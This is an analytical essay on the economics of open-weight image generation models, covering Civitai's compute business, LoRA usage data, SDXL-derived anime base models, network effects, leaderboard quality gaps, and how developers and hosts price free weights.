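Most downloads from Civitai are free, and the company sells computing instead. Visitors without a suitable graphics card can pay in credits called Buzz to generate pictures on the site with the models it hosts, or to train a LoRA there on pictures they upload. A promotional review by WeShop AI, a company with its own image tools, describes a membership at $10 or $20 a month that includes a monthly allowance of Buzz and moves members to the front of the queue at busy times.

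Civitai also lets users pay each other. Its November 2026 updates, collected in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), mention tips on generation jobs and gift links for gated models, whose makers limit access to them. Users can also offer a bounty, a payment for work they describe. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers every public bounty request from the first 14 months and finds that tools for steering models dominated this market. Buyers were therefore often paying for the means to make pictures themselves, and these payments reward the people who make variants.

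Civitai's main cost is renting GPUs. Runpod, a hosting provider, supplies computing for training. Salad, which rents out spare computing power, says in the headline of an undated case study that Civitai generates 10 million images a day on Salad's network. Civitai doesn't have to train a base model because developers publish theirs, and its users contribute the variants. *Civiverse* (2024) reports that Civitai has received venture capital from Andreessen Horowitz. Its dependence on card payments is a weakness, and in April 2026 pressure from payment processors led it to move adult material to a separate site, Civitai.red.

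Chen and colleagues put Civitai's training volume at 868,069 LoRAs a month. The number comes from an advertising case study by Runpod, a Civitai supplier, in which an unnamed Civitai engineer gives it as the total for "last month alone". Runpod had an earlier copy online by June 2025, so the figure is a count for a single month no later than the first half of 2025, not a current rate.

The figure of 868,069 LoRAs a month is still plausible. A later version of the Runpod case study mentions more than 500 GPUs in use at once. If 500 GPUs ran day and night for 30 days, they would have about 25 minutes for each LoRA, which is reasonable for a small file on an older base model. The same document gives a figure of 2.6 million images a month, but this is not independent confirmation, because Civitai makes three preview images for each LoRA, and three times 868,069 is about 2.6 million.

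One month's training on Civitai produced nearly four times as many LoRAs as the site's entire collection had in January 2025. People must therefore keep private or discard most of the LoRAs they train there. A person may train several before getting one right, or want a LoRA of a pet that nobody else would download. The training figure is good evidence that many people pay to modify models, but it is a poor measure of how many useful variants a base model has.

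### What the usage data show

*Civiverse* is a dataset of 6,546,165 pictures that people posted on Civitai between October 2023 and April 2024, roughly 30,000 a day. The records come from Civitai's public API. Each has a link to the picture, the time of posting and an anonymised user code. Where available, it also gives the prompt, settings such as the number of steps, and the names of the checkpoint, the autoencoder and any LoRAs. Researchers can use these records to count how often people use a particular variant, which they can't learn from the number of files on a site.

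These records are incomplete. The dataset mixes pictures made on the site with pictures made elsewhere and uploaded, and an uploaded file lists its LoRAs only if the program that made it recorded them and nothing later removed them. People also post only pictures they like or want others to see, so someone who makes 500 product pictures for a shop would not appear in the data. Salad's 10 million images a day and the 30,000 posted a day come from different periods, but if the two are even roughly comparable, more than 99% of pictures never appear in the gallery.

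*ImageGem* (2025) covers a longer period, from September 2023 to January 2025, and links 57,000 users to 242,000 models. According to its supplement, a small number of models and pictures get much of the attention and the rest get very little each. *What Lurks Within?* lists "celebrity", "game" and "cartoon" among the most frequent categories of tag on Civitai, which gives an idea of what people make LoRAs for.

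People also combine variants. Chen and colleagues describe merging several LoRAs as common practice and say that users often upload a successful mixture as a new model. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models made for harmful services, provides a rough check on how common such uploads are. Of the 1,141 checkpoints and 22,806 LoRAs it covers from several sites, 22,952 were made by fine-tuning and only 211 by merging, including 63 described as LoRAs merged into a checkpoint. These figures suggest that people mix variants mainly while making pictures and seldom publish the result as a separate file, though makers do not always disclose merges and models for harmful services may not be typical.

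### From SDXL to Pony, Illustrious and NoobAI

Most checkpoints on Civitai are modest changes to a base model, and LoRAs for the base usually still work on them. Chen and colleagues give the example of users loading a LoRA trained on DreamShaper on majicMIX, another hobbyist checkpoint. A few checkpoints differ so much from the model they were built on that people treat them as base models themselves, and the best-known of these are based on SDXL.

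A developer known as AstraliteHeart released Pony Diffusion V6 XL in January 2024 after fine-tuning SDXL on about 2.6 million pictures, mainly anime, cartoons, furry art and the My Little Pony fan art that gave the model its name. The training captions included the short tags that fans use to label drawings, along with codes rating each picture's quality. Users write prompts the same way, as strings of tags instead of sentences.

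OnomaAI, a South Korean company, released Illustrious XL later in 2024. The company started from Kohaku XL, another hobbyist version of SDXL, rather than from Pony, and trained it on pictures and tags from Danbooru, a large collection of anime art. Laxhar Lab, a small volunteer group, then trained Illustrious further on a larger set of tagged pictures and released the result as NoobAI-XL. NoobAI-XL is therefore at least three rounds of fine-tuning away from SDXL, each by different people.

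All these models have the same structure as SDXL, so an SDXL LoRA loads on any of them without an error. But the results are often poor, because training on millions of pictures changes the weights far more than ordinary fine-tuning does. The new models also respond to different prompt words. A character LoRA for Pony works better if it is trained on Pony.

Once enough people do that, the checkpoint has its own add-ons and the sharing sites give it a separate label. The sites in *Monet* list Illustrious, Pony and NoobAI as base models separate from SDXL. In *ImageGem*, 31% of the models belong to Pony and only 12% to SDXL itself, so about a year after its release Pony had more than twice as many models as SDXL. The proportion depends on the sample. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, published in December 2024, gives SDXL and its variants together only 25% of Civitai's LoRAs, possibly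 because its data are older.

By September 2026 Illustrious had overtaken Pony, at least among the models in *Monet*. Of the 22,135 that name their base, 7,917 use Illustrious and 4,779 use Pony. Both descend from SDXL, but Stability AI, which made SDXL, developed neither. A base model can thus remain widely used through its descendants even when few people still use the original.

### The compatibility effect

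A base model with many LoRAs is more useful than an equally good one with few, so it attracts more users. People who make LoRAs want others to use them, so they tend to choose the base with the most users. Economists call this feedback an indirect network effect. Game consoles are the standard example, since studios write games for the console with the most players, and those games attract more players.

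The effect can keep people on an old model after a better one has come out. Suppose $q_O$ and $q_N$ are the value to a user of the old and the new base without any add-ons, $v(M_O)$ and $v(M_N)$ the extra value of the add-ons available for each, and $s$ the cost of moving, such as a bigger graphics card or a new way of writing prompts. The user gains by moving only if

$$q_N - q_O > v(M_O) - v(M_N) + s$$

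When a new base model comes out, $v(M_N)$ is close to zero, so the model has to be better by a wide margin before the first users move. If too few move, makers have no reason to switch, and $v(M_N)$ stays low.

Add-ons matter to a user only if that user wants them. Someone who draws a comic with twelve character LoRAs loses all twelve by switching to another base model. Retraining them would cost only about six dollars at Batifol's price, but it requires the original training images, which other makers seldom share. Only 26 of the models in *Monet* name their training datasets, although makers of harmful models have more reason than most to withhold this information. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) found detailed training records in fewer than a quarter of 63,288 LoRA files on one large platform.

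Li and colleagues hoped to strengthen the cycle with software that finds and combines LoRAs automatically. They argue that people would then use more LoRAs, which would give makers more reason to produce good ones. But they also point out that LoRAs reveal gaps in what the base model can do. This weakens the argument for staying with an old base, because many LoRAs exist to add something the old model could not draw, and a better model may be able to draw it unaided. As the base improves, $q_N$ rises and part of $v(M_O)$ disappears because users no longer need those files. Reference pictures also reduce the need for LoRAs of a single product or person.

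Users can also keep more than one base model. A second model takes up only disk space, provided the graphics card can run it, whereas a gamer may not be able to afford a second console. Someone can use Illustrious for anime and FLUX for photographs in the same program. So the compatibility effect can keep an old model in use without preventing people from adopting a new one.

Makers can rebuild a supply of add-ons quickly when they want to. ComfyUI Wiki's *ilkerzgi Releases Over 1,500 Krea 2 Style LoRAs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a user called ilkerzgi released 1,503 style LoRAs for Krea 2, a newer open-weight base model. They include 619 illustration styles, 289 painterly ones and 173 photographic ones. The library's page, fal's *Krea 2 Style LoRAs*, also shows one style trained on eight newer base models, including both sizes of FLUX.2 [klein], Qwen-Image and Z-Image, with five pictures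 and 100 steps each. Such quick LoRAs are rough, and ilkerzgi invites others to retrain them with more pictures and steps. But it no longer takes thousands of hobbyists years to supply basic styles for a new base model. LoRAs for particular characters and unusual subjects are harder to replace in bulk, because someone has to care enough to collect the pictures.

### Have old base models kept their users?

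The available counts measure different things, and none covers the whole field.

| Sample | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ImageGem*: 242,000 models on Civitai | September 2023 to January 2025 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 41%, Pony 31%, SDXL 12%, FLUX.1 9% |
| Hugging Face: download counters | March 2026 | SDXL 1.78 million, Stable Diffusion 1.5 1.51 million, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 86,500, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 6,760 |
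| *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*: 63,288 LoRAs on one platform | July 2026 | Qwen-Image 1.5%, Z-Image 1.4% |
| *Monet*: 22,135 models made for harmful services | September 2026 | Illustrious 36%, Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 22%, Pony 22% |

Hugging Face's *Image Generation* gives download counts, which are the clearest sign that old models are still in use. In March 2026, the count for SDXL was about 20 times that for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a newer model from the same company. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, was not far behind SDXL. However, the counts include every time a program fetches the files, so they cover automated tests and old research code as well as people making pictures. Software written for a model keeps using it, which is also a kind of compatibility effect but has little to do with LoRAs.

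Hardware may also explain why people still use Stable Diffusion 1.5. It runs on graphics cards that cannot hold the larger new models, and people with such cards would stay with it even if it had no add-ons. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium allows a partial test, because its denoising network is smaller than SDXL's. Its download counter stood at only 6,760, which suggests that small size is not enough to make a model popular. This comparison is not clean either, because early users complained about its picture quality, a licence dispute put others off, and people have to accept terms before downloading it, which cuts out many automated requests.

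The evidence on new LoRAs is less favourable to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model. *What Lurks Within?* found in April 2025 that it was still the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai, but the paper counted everything people had ever uploaded and kept there. A model that was popular for two years can lead such a count long after most makers have stopped using it. Chen and colleagues counted new uploads and found 261 LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, then nearly three years old, on LibLib in one month in the summer of 2025. Civitai gained about 11,000 models of all kinds a month during 2024, so the group still making LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 seems small, even allowing for the difference between the sites.

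FLUX.1 shows how fast makers can move to a new model. It came out in August 2024, and by January 2025 it accounted for 9% of the models in *ImageGem*, or about 22,000. If Civitai's collection grew steadily, that would be roughly a third of everything people added after the release. The estimate is crude because it combines two datasets and uploads may have been speeding up. Still, the existing LoRAs can hardly have locked FLUX.1 out if it gained 22,000 models of its own in five months. The compatibility argument requires a new model to be better by a wide margin, and FLUX.1 was much better than SDXL at following prompts and drawing text and hands.

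Qwen-Image and Z-Image have attracted fewer LoRAs than FLUX.1. Each had about 900 in the July 2026 sample, fewer than ilkerzgi alone made for Krea 2, although Z-Image had been out for about eight months and Qwen-Image for longer. The sample's platform is unnamed and may not be Civitai, so the comparison with FLUX.1 is loose, but the difference is large. Both models had to compete with FLUX and the SDXL family, and they arrived after reference pictures had already replaced many of the simpler LoRAs. People may therefore be using Qwen-Image unmodified rather than avoiding it.

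The compatibility effect looks strongest in anime. Illustrious, Pony and Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 account for 79% of the models in *Monet* that name a base. SDXL itself, NoobAI, FLUX, Qwen-Image and all others make up the remaining 21%. The sample exaggerates the effect because makers of harmful models prefer Pony and Illustrious, which were trained on large amounts of sexual art that the big developers filter out. But anime fans also depend more than most users on LoRAs of particular characters and on a vocabulary of tags that newer general models do not share, so a new base has to replace both.

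Hobbyists have already begun to build on Anima, a newer base model for anime. ComfyUI Wiki lists a fine-tuned version, Anima-Light-Lavender, that accepts long captions in ordinary sentences, so its users don't need to write in tags.

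## Where open-weight models stand in the market, and who releases them

Hobbyists on the sharing sites are only part of the market for AI pictures. People also compare open-weight models with closed ones by downloads, variants made, pictures generated, quality rankings and revenue. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Hugging Face's download counter for SDXL stood at 1.78 million in March 2026, but SDXL ranks 161st of 165 in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, an independent ranking of models released up to September 2026.

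### What each measure leaves out

Automated requests inflate download counts, but the counts can also understate use. A studio that downloads a model once and uses it for a year adds only one to the count.

The best-known download figure for FLUX comes from an investor. Air Street Press' *Black Forest Labs raises $300M to power frontier visual intelligence*, published in December 2025 to announce Air Street's own investment, reports more than 400 million downloads and calls FLUX the most widely deployed image system in the world. The post doesn't name the download sites or explain the counting method. FLUX.1 came out in August 2024, so 400 million downloads would mean an average of 25 million a month. That would be about 14 times SDXL's monthly downloads on Hugging Face, whose counters normally cover 30 days. This is possible if the total includes every version of FLUX, copies on several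 sites and repeated requests from servers. But the total doesn't show how many people use FLUX, and it doesn't support the claim about deployment.

Counts of variants show how much people want to change a model, not how often they use it, and they leave out unpublished LoRAs.

Counts of pictures have a similar problem, because a picture made on someone's own computer leaves no public record. The claim that 80% of AI images came from Stable Diffusion comes from an August 2023 estimate by Everypixel Journal, a trade blog. It attributed about 12.6 billion of 15.5 billion pictures to Stable Diffusion, including everything made with services and programs built on the model. Any such total depends on guesses about how many people use the model and how many pictures each of them makes. Even if the Stable Diffusion figure were four times too high, the model would still have accounted for about half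 of all the pictures, because the estimate for its rivals was only 2.9 billion. It is therefore fair to say that most AI images in mid-2023 came from Stable Diffusion, but 80% is too exact. The estimate also predates FLUX and every current OpenAI and Google model, so it is no guide to the market in 2026.

Pictures made through a hosting provider usually count towards the provider's totals. Salad's 10 million images a day, for example, are counted as Civitai's, whichever base model produced them. Artificial Analysis lists two faster versions of FLUX.2 [dev] under fal, the hosting provider that made them, and several versions of Ideogram 4.0 under Pruna AI. The video-editing company invideo sells access to more than 200 models through a single assistant, so its customers may not know whose model they are using.

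Quality rankings compare models as their developers released them. The 165 entries on Artificial Analysis' list include neither Pony nor Illustrious, although hobbyists make more LoRAs for these two than for SDXL, the model they are based on. Revenue leaves out everyone who uses a model without paying, and much of what people do pay goes to hosts rather than to the developers.

### The quality gap in late 2026

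Two independent sites run large rankings of image models. Both show people two pictures made from the same prompt by unnamed models and ask which is better. Arena collects these votes from its visitors. Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* uses a panel recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies, together with public votes cast before 2026. The sites turn the votes into Elo scores, a system from chess. On the usual scale, a model that is $d$ points ahead should win a share of comparisons equal to

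$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead wins 76%. The table uses this formula to compare the best closed and best open-weight model in each ranking. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Ranking | Best closed model | Google's best | Best open-weight model | Share of votes for the best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
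| Artificial Analysis, text to image | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, 1195 | 1124 | Qwen-Image-2.1, 1035 | 72% |
| Arena, text to image | OpenAI, 1427 | 1325 | Alibaba, 1225 | 76% |
| Artificial Analysis, editing | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, 1181 | 1108 | Qwen-Image-2.1, 1074 | 65% |
| Arena, editing | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, 1519 | 1427 | Qwen-Image-2.1, about 1367 | about 70% |

In Arena's (2026) editing ranking of 16 November, OpenAI's first-placed model leads Qwen-Image-2.1 by about 150 Elo points, so voters prefer it in roughly seven comparisons out of ten. Arena describes Qwen-Image-2.1 as reaching 90% of the top score, which makes the two models look closer than they are. Elo scores have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model would raise that figure to 94% without changing the gap.

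Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open-weight model, ranks 18th in both of Artificial Analysis' rankings. The oldest model ahead of it in each is Google's Nano Banana Pro, from November 2025, so it is about ten months behind the closed models. The quality gap is smaller for editing images than for generating them from scratch, and Google's best editing model would beat Qwen-Image-2.1 only about 55% of the time.

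The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models narrowed in 2024, but it is clearly wider now than it was two years ago. On Artificial Analysis' list, which may leave out some older models, Midjourney v6 was 197 points ahead of SDXL when it came out in December 2023. FLUX.1 [dev] cut the gap to 49 points in August 2024, when the strongest closed model was Black Forest Labs' own FLUX.1 [pro]. By November 2025 Nano Banana Pro was 100 points ahead of FLUX.2 [dev], and in September 2026 the gap was 160 points.

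These figures depend on who votes. Artificial Analysis scored GPT Image 2 at 1339 and Nvidia's open-weight Cosmos3-Super at 1230 in an earlier version of its text-to-image ranking, which was based on public votes. The gap between the two models was 109 points then and is 178 now. A difference of 20 or 30 points between two open-weight models therefore means little.

There is less evidence on text rendering, meaning legible and correctly spelled words inside a picture, because the overall tables do not separate it out. Arena does score it as a separate category. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026), its closed model gained 91 points in that category over its predecessor, compared with 79 points overall. If other closed models are improving in the same way, the gap between open and closed models is probably at least as wide in text rendering as it is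 overall, but that is a guess from one company's results.

Midjourney is hard to rank because it offers no API for testers to use, and Artificial Analysis lists none of its models newer than an early version of v7 from April 2025. That version scores 878, below Z-Image Turbo and the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein].

Developers usually rate their own models more favorably than Artificial Analysis' voters do. *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Alibaba put Qwen-Image-2.1 ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2 on an internal benchmark, but Artificial Analysis' voters prefer the Google model about 63% of the time. *Wan-Image* (Wan Team, 2026) reports human evaluations in which Alibaba's Wan 2.7 image model beat OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, but Wan 2.7 is 115 points behind on Artificial Analysis' list.

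Black Forest Labs' October 2026 ranking for FLUX 3 Image Klein is also internal. It puts the model first for text to image, editing and work with several reference pictures, ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1 and Krea 2. The only closed models it includes are Ideogram 4.5 and the company's own FLUX.2 [pro], so it doesn't compare the model with those from OpenAI or Google. The company also reports that the model scores 91 points higher than FLUX.2 [klein] 9B for text to image and 70 points higher for editing. Adding those gains to Artificial Analysis' scores for the older model gives 1032 for text to image and 1085 for editing, compared with 1035 and 1074 for Qwen-Image-2.1. Elo gains in one ranking don't translate exactly to another, but this rough check suggests that the two models are about level.

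Businesses cannot freely use the strongest open-weight models. The two best open-weight models on Arena carry Alibaba's research licence and Ideogram's own licence. The best model under a standard permissive licence is Nvidia's, which ranks 27th with 1164 points. OpenAI's best model would win about 82% of comparisons against it.

### Where open weights lead

People choose open-weight models mostly for reasons that a vote between two pictures cannot measure, such as being able to run the model on their own machine. FLUX 3 Image Klein works on Nvidia gaming cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory, and Qwen-Image-2.1 makes a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a high-end gaming card from 2020. invideo's *Open Source Image Models* (2026) calls keeping data in-house the deciding factor for regulated industries and work on unreleased products. VentureBeat's *Open source Qwen-Image-2512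 launches to compete with Google's Nano Banana Pro* also cites predictable costs and the ability to adapt a model to a particular region.

Open-weight models are also strong in specialised styles. People who use Illustrious care whether a minor anime character has the right hairpin, which a general voter cannot judge. Demand for narrow tools can be large. invideo reports that one hobbyist's LoRA for changing the camera angle in Qwen-Image's editing models had about 205,000 downloads on Hugging Face.

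Open-weight models also lead in adult content, largely because the big closed services restrict or refuse it, while anyone can run a model such as Pony at home. Adult content probably accounts for a large share of hobbyist use, though nobody can measure what people generate on private computers.

Open-weight models still cost less to use than closed ones, but the gap has narrowed. At Artificial Analysis' list prices, a million pictures cost $210,700 with GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at its highest setting, $67,000 with Nano Banana 2 and $5,000 with Z-Image Turbo, an open-weight model. A company running Z-Image Turbo itself could pay less. At one picture a second and two dollars an hour for an H800, a million pictures take 278 hours and cost about $556, not counting staff or idle GPU time.

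However, Meta's closed Muse Image model scores 77 points above Qwen-Image-2.1 and costs one cent per picture, or $10,000 per million. A company that switched from Muse Image to its own copy of Z-Image Turbo would save about $9,400 on a million pictures, which may not cover a month of an engineer's time. Price alone is a weak reason to run a model at that scale, but it is a stronger one at a hundred million pictures, where the saving approaches a million dollars.

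### What closed rivals earn

Midjourney is the natural comparison because it sells almost only image generation, by subscription, and keeps its weights private. In *Discord's Midjourney Deal Could Supercharge Its Revenue*, an undated article in The Information, Clark reported that Midjourney was profitable without venture funding and had almost 15 million users and hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

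More exact figures are hard to trust. Latka's *Midjourney revenue* (2026), a page from a company that sells business data, gives $200 million as the most recent reported figure, up from $50 million a year earlier, citing Bloomberg in January 2024. The page also lists figures of $300 million and $500 million, and puts the number of customers at 100,000. That customer count is inconsistent with all three revenue figures, because Midjourney's most expensive plan costs $120 a month, so 100,000 people could pay at most $144 million a year.

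AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) for January, a list of AI applications, gives Midjourney's revenue as $500 million and its staff as 131. A month later, AI Magazine reported over $200 million in annual recurring revenue and fewer than 50 employees, but the same entry also lists 173 employees. The $200 million figure from January 2024 is therefore the best supported, although it is almost three years old. Revenue may well have grown since, but the higher figures have no clear source.

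Midjourney earned that money when it was far better than any model people could download. SDXL was then the strongest open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' list, and voters would have preferred Midjourney v6 to it about three times out of four. Midjourney has since lost that lead, at least in the versions Artificial Analysis has tested. If Midjourney is still earning as much, its customers are paying for its look and the convenience of not having to set anything up.

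OpenAI and Google sell image generation as part of much larger products and publish no separate revenue for it. The Air Street post that announced 400 million downloads of the open-weight FLUX models contains no revenue figure, only the statement that Black Forest Labs had gone from zero to "significant scale".

### Who releases weights, and why

Most developers of open-weight models also keep some models closed. Their choices depend largely on where the rest of their income comes from.

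| Developer | Main business | Public weights | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud computing | Qwen-Image to December 2025, Qwen-Image-2.1, Z-Image, Wan to 2.2 | Qwen-Image-2.0 and 3.0, Wan 2.5 to 2.7 |
| Tencent | Games, messaging, advertising | HunyuanImage 2.1 and 3.0 | HunyuanImage 3.5 (Preview) |
| Baidu | Search advertising | ERNIE Image | None on Artificial Analysis' list |
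| Nvidia | Chips | Cosmos3 | None on Artificial Analysis' list |
| Krea | Design app | Krea 2 Raw and Turbo | Krea 2 Medium and Large, Krea 3 Ultra |
| Ideogram | Image app | Ideogram 4.0 | Ideogram 4.5 |
| Black Forest Labs | Selling access to its models | FLUX.2 [dev] and [klein], FLUX 3 Image Klein | FLUX.2 [pro], [flex] and [max], FLUX 3.1 Image |

Alibaba has released more strong image models than anyone else, and it can afford to because it earns its money from shopping and cloud computing. A popular model advertises Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing and sells access to the company's closed models. Alibaba also gets free development work from hobbyists. According to invideo, it merged popular community LoRAs directly into Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an editing model from late 2025.

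Over the past year Alibaba has withheld the weights of several new models. Wan, its line of video and image models, was open up to version 2.2, but versions 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 are available only through paid or hosted services. Qwen-Image-2.0 launched without weights in early 2026. The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy and PowerPoint slides* reported that most users expected the weights to follow, because Alibaba had released those of the first Qwen-Image about a month after its launch. In August, invideo still listed version 2.0 as API-only. Alibaba launched Qwen-Image-3.0 in July, also without weights.

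Alibaba published weights again on 20 September, for Qwen-Image-2.1, but under stricter terms. Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, found that the four earlier Qwen image models on Hugging Face all carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Companies that want to use version 2.1 must request a commercial licence from Alibaba's Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory. Cornelißen expects many firms to stay with the older models, even though they are weaker. These firms may not lose much, because the December 2025 version is only 37 points behind on Artificial Analysis' list, which means voters would choose the new model about 55% of the time.

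Alibaba's best text-to-image model, Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, still cannot be downloaded. It scores 1088, 53 points more than version 2.1, and costs 4 cents a picture. It looks as if Alibaba began by giving models away to win users and now has models good enough to sell. Competition may also play a part, since several other Chinese companies publish comparable weights and an older model earns little as a paid product.

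Tencent and Baidu have similar reasons to release open weights. Neither depends on selling images or has a model near the top of the rankings, so they lose few sales by releasing models for free and gain users they would not otherwise have. Tencent's open-weight HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct is within 10 points of Qwen-Image-2.1 at editing, but Tencent released its latest model, HunyuanImage 3.5, in September 2026 as a paid preview without weights. Baidu released ERNIE Image in April 2026 in a standard and a faster version, which score 913 and 923 for text to image.

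Nvidia gains more directly from open-weight models, because people who run models themselves need GPUs. It publishes its own Cosmos3 models and helped Black Forest Labs prepare versions of FLUX 3 Image Klein that fit on smaller Nvidia cards.

Krea and Ideogram earn money from apps, and a downloadable model can bring people to those apps. On 23 June 2026, Krea released Krea 2 Raw, meant for fine-tuning, and the faster Krea 2 Turbo, but kept the larger Krea 2 models for its API. Hobbyists responded quickly, and ilkerzgi's 1,503 style LoRAs appeared the same month. The downloadable model is nearly as good as the two closed ones, scoring 1114 on Arena against their 1115 and 1128. Krea has since released Krea 3 Ultra, a closed model that ranks 11th for editing on Arena.

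Ideogram is more cautious. Anyone who accepts its terms can download the weights of Ideogram 4.0 but cannot use them commercially, so a freelancer who wants to sell a logo must use Ideogram's subscription or API. Researchers and hobbyists can still try the model, and other companies have built faster versions of it. fal's fastest version costs $7.50 per 1,000 images, compared with $60 for Ideogram's standard version, but scores 20 points lower. Ideogram has not released the weights of its newer model, Ideogram 4.5.

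Specialist laboratories such as Black Forest Labs and Stability AI have the hardest choice, because they have no shopping site or chip business to pay for training, and the weights they publish compete with the models they sell. Artificial Analysis scores the downloadable FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000 and the paid FLUX.2 [pro] at 1002, which is well within the margin of error. Black Forest Labs charged $30 for 1,000 pictures from [pro], while the list price for [dev] was $12.

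## Why free weights leave the developer little to charge for

A developer that publishes its weights has to recover the cost of training from a product that people can get for free, and it cannot take the weights back. Any hosting provider, and anyone with a good enough graphics card, can make the same pictures, so the price falls towards the cost of computing. People who improve the model own their improvements and can use them without paying the developer. Customers pay whoever runs the app, even if that is not the developer. Other companies keep releasing free models of similar quality, so no lead lasts long, and the developer still has to pay for its next model.

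Much of this applies to any invention that is easy to copy. The economist David Teece explained in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) why innovators often earn little while customers and imitators do well. When imitation is easy, he argued, the profits tend to go to the owners of complementary assets. These are the other things a customer needs before the invention is useful, such as factories, shops and repair services.

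Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* uses the example of EMI, the British company that developed the CAT scanner. EMI brought its scanner to the United States in 1973, lost its lead there within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. Hospitals needed training, support and repairs, which EMI was not set up to provide, and later entrants took over the market.

### Copies are free and permanent

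Model weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy. The file for FLUX 3 Image Klein takes up 11.2 gigabytes, less than many computer games. If Black Forest Labs deleted the original, everyone who had downloaded it could keep using and sharing their copies.

Teece calls protection tight when a company can keep others from using its technology, as Coca-Cola does with its syrup formula. Protection is loose when that is almost impossible, as with the simplex algorithm, an optimisation method that anyone can use after reading about it. Published weights are at least as hard to protect, because people can run them without understanding how they work.

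Closed developers are much better protected from copying. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's framework to generative AI. They expect patents to offer little protection, partly because researchers publish their main ideas, but conclude that the leading firms can still keep rivals from copying them by hiding their weights, training data and methods. Much of the skill of training is also hard to write down. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the secret that rivals can use most easily.

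A developer that releases its weights still keeps its other secrets, so a rival can modify FLUX.2 without learning how to build its successor. Old weights also lose value; SDXL, for example, is now near the bottom of the quality rankings. A developer can therefore use each free release to advertise a newer model that it keeps closed. This is a good solution that several companies now use, but the income comes from the closed model. The free one earns nothing directly unless its licence makes some users pay.

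### The price falls towards the cost of computing

FLUX.2 [klein] 4B is a good test of this claim because its Apache 2.0 licence lets any host sell it. Black Forest Labs' *Overview*, a price list from before FLUX 3, gives 1.4 cents for the first megapixel. The host Runware sells two versions of the model. Runware's *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B* lists the distilled version, which makes a picture in four steps, at 0.06 cents. Runware's *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* lists the slow version, which is meant for fine-tuning, at 0.19 cents.

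Cloudflare (2026) also fixes the distilled model at four steps. Cloudflare's *flux-2-klein-4b* lists a price of $0.000287 per tile of 512 by 512 pixels, so a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, which has four tiles, costs about 0.115 cents. The table also includes prices from DeepInfra's *FLUX-2-klein-4b*, RunComfy's *Flux 2 Klein 4B* and fal's *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B*. fal offers the model at a second address too, at a different price. All the prices are from 2026, but not from the same day.

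| Seller | One picture of 1024 by 1024 | Compared with Black Forest Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | 1.4 cents | |
| DeepInfra | 1.4 cents | the same |
| fal, "distilled" address | 1.4 cents | the same |
| fal, main address | 0.5 cents | about a third |
| RunComfy, limited-time offer | 0.3 cents | about a fifth |
| Cloudflare | 0.115 cents | about a twelfth |
| Runware | 0.06 cents | about a twenty-third |

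Runware's price is close to the cost of computing. At two dollars an hour, an H800 costs 0.056 cents a second, and this model makes a picture in less than a second on modern hardware. A developer that matched Runware's price would have almost nothing left for training. People with their own graphics card pay even less. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, 13 gigabytes of graphics memory is enough to run the model. If a card draws 450 watts for two seconds, the electricity costs less than a hundredth of a cent at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

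Hosts do not make especially large profits from free weights either. Teece distinguishes generic assets, such as ordinary equipment for making running shoes, from specialised ones that fit only one invention, such as the repair shops that Mazda needed for its rotary engine. GPUs are generic, since any host can rent them and run any model on them. Hosts that offer nothing else therefore have to compete on price, and most of the gain goes to their customers.

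Black Forest Labs charges 4 cents for a picture from its closed model FLUX1.1 [pro], and Prodia, another host, charges the same. Prodia cannot undercut the developer because it has no other source for the model. But it charges 0.25 cents for a picture from the open-source FLUX.1 [schnell], generated in four steps.

FLUX.2 [klein] 9B is an intermediate case, because the public can download it but its licence is non-commercial. Cloudflare's *flux-2-klein-9b* lists a price of 1.5 cents for the first megapixel, the same as Black Forest Labs' price and 13 times what Cloudflare charges for the 4B model. The larger model has only a little over twice as many weights, so computing costs cannot explain the difference, and the licence probably does. But Runware's *FLUX.2 [klein] 9B* lists a price of 0.078 cents and describes the model as available for commercial use. A restrictive licence therefore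 does not guarantee a high price, possibly because hosts have agreed different terms with Black Forest Labs.

The DeepInfra example does not fit the argument well. If buyers always went to the cheapest seller, nobody could charge 1.4 cents for a picture that costs 0.06 cents elsewhere, and fal could not sell the same model at two prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that prices for language models of similar ability also stayed far apart.

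A developer can charge more than other hosts for an open model, but mostly to small customers, probably because they would save little by switching. A thousand pictures cost $14 at Black Forest Labs and 60 cents at Runware. At 10 million pictures a day, the volume Salad gives for Civitai, the bills would be $140,000 and $6,000 a day, a difference any company would notice. Large companies do sign contracts with Black Forest Labs, but mainly for things they cannot download, such as closed models, business licences and help from its engineers.

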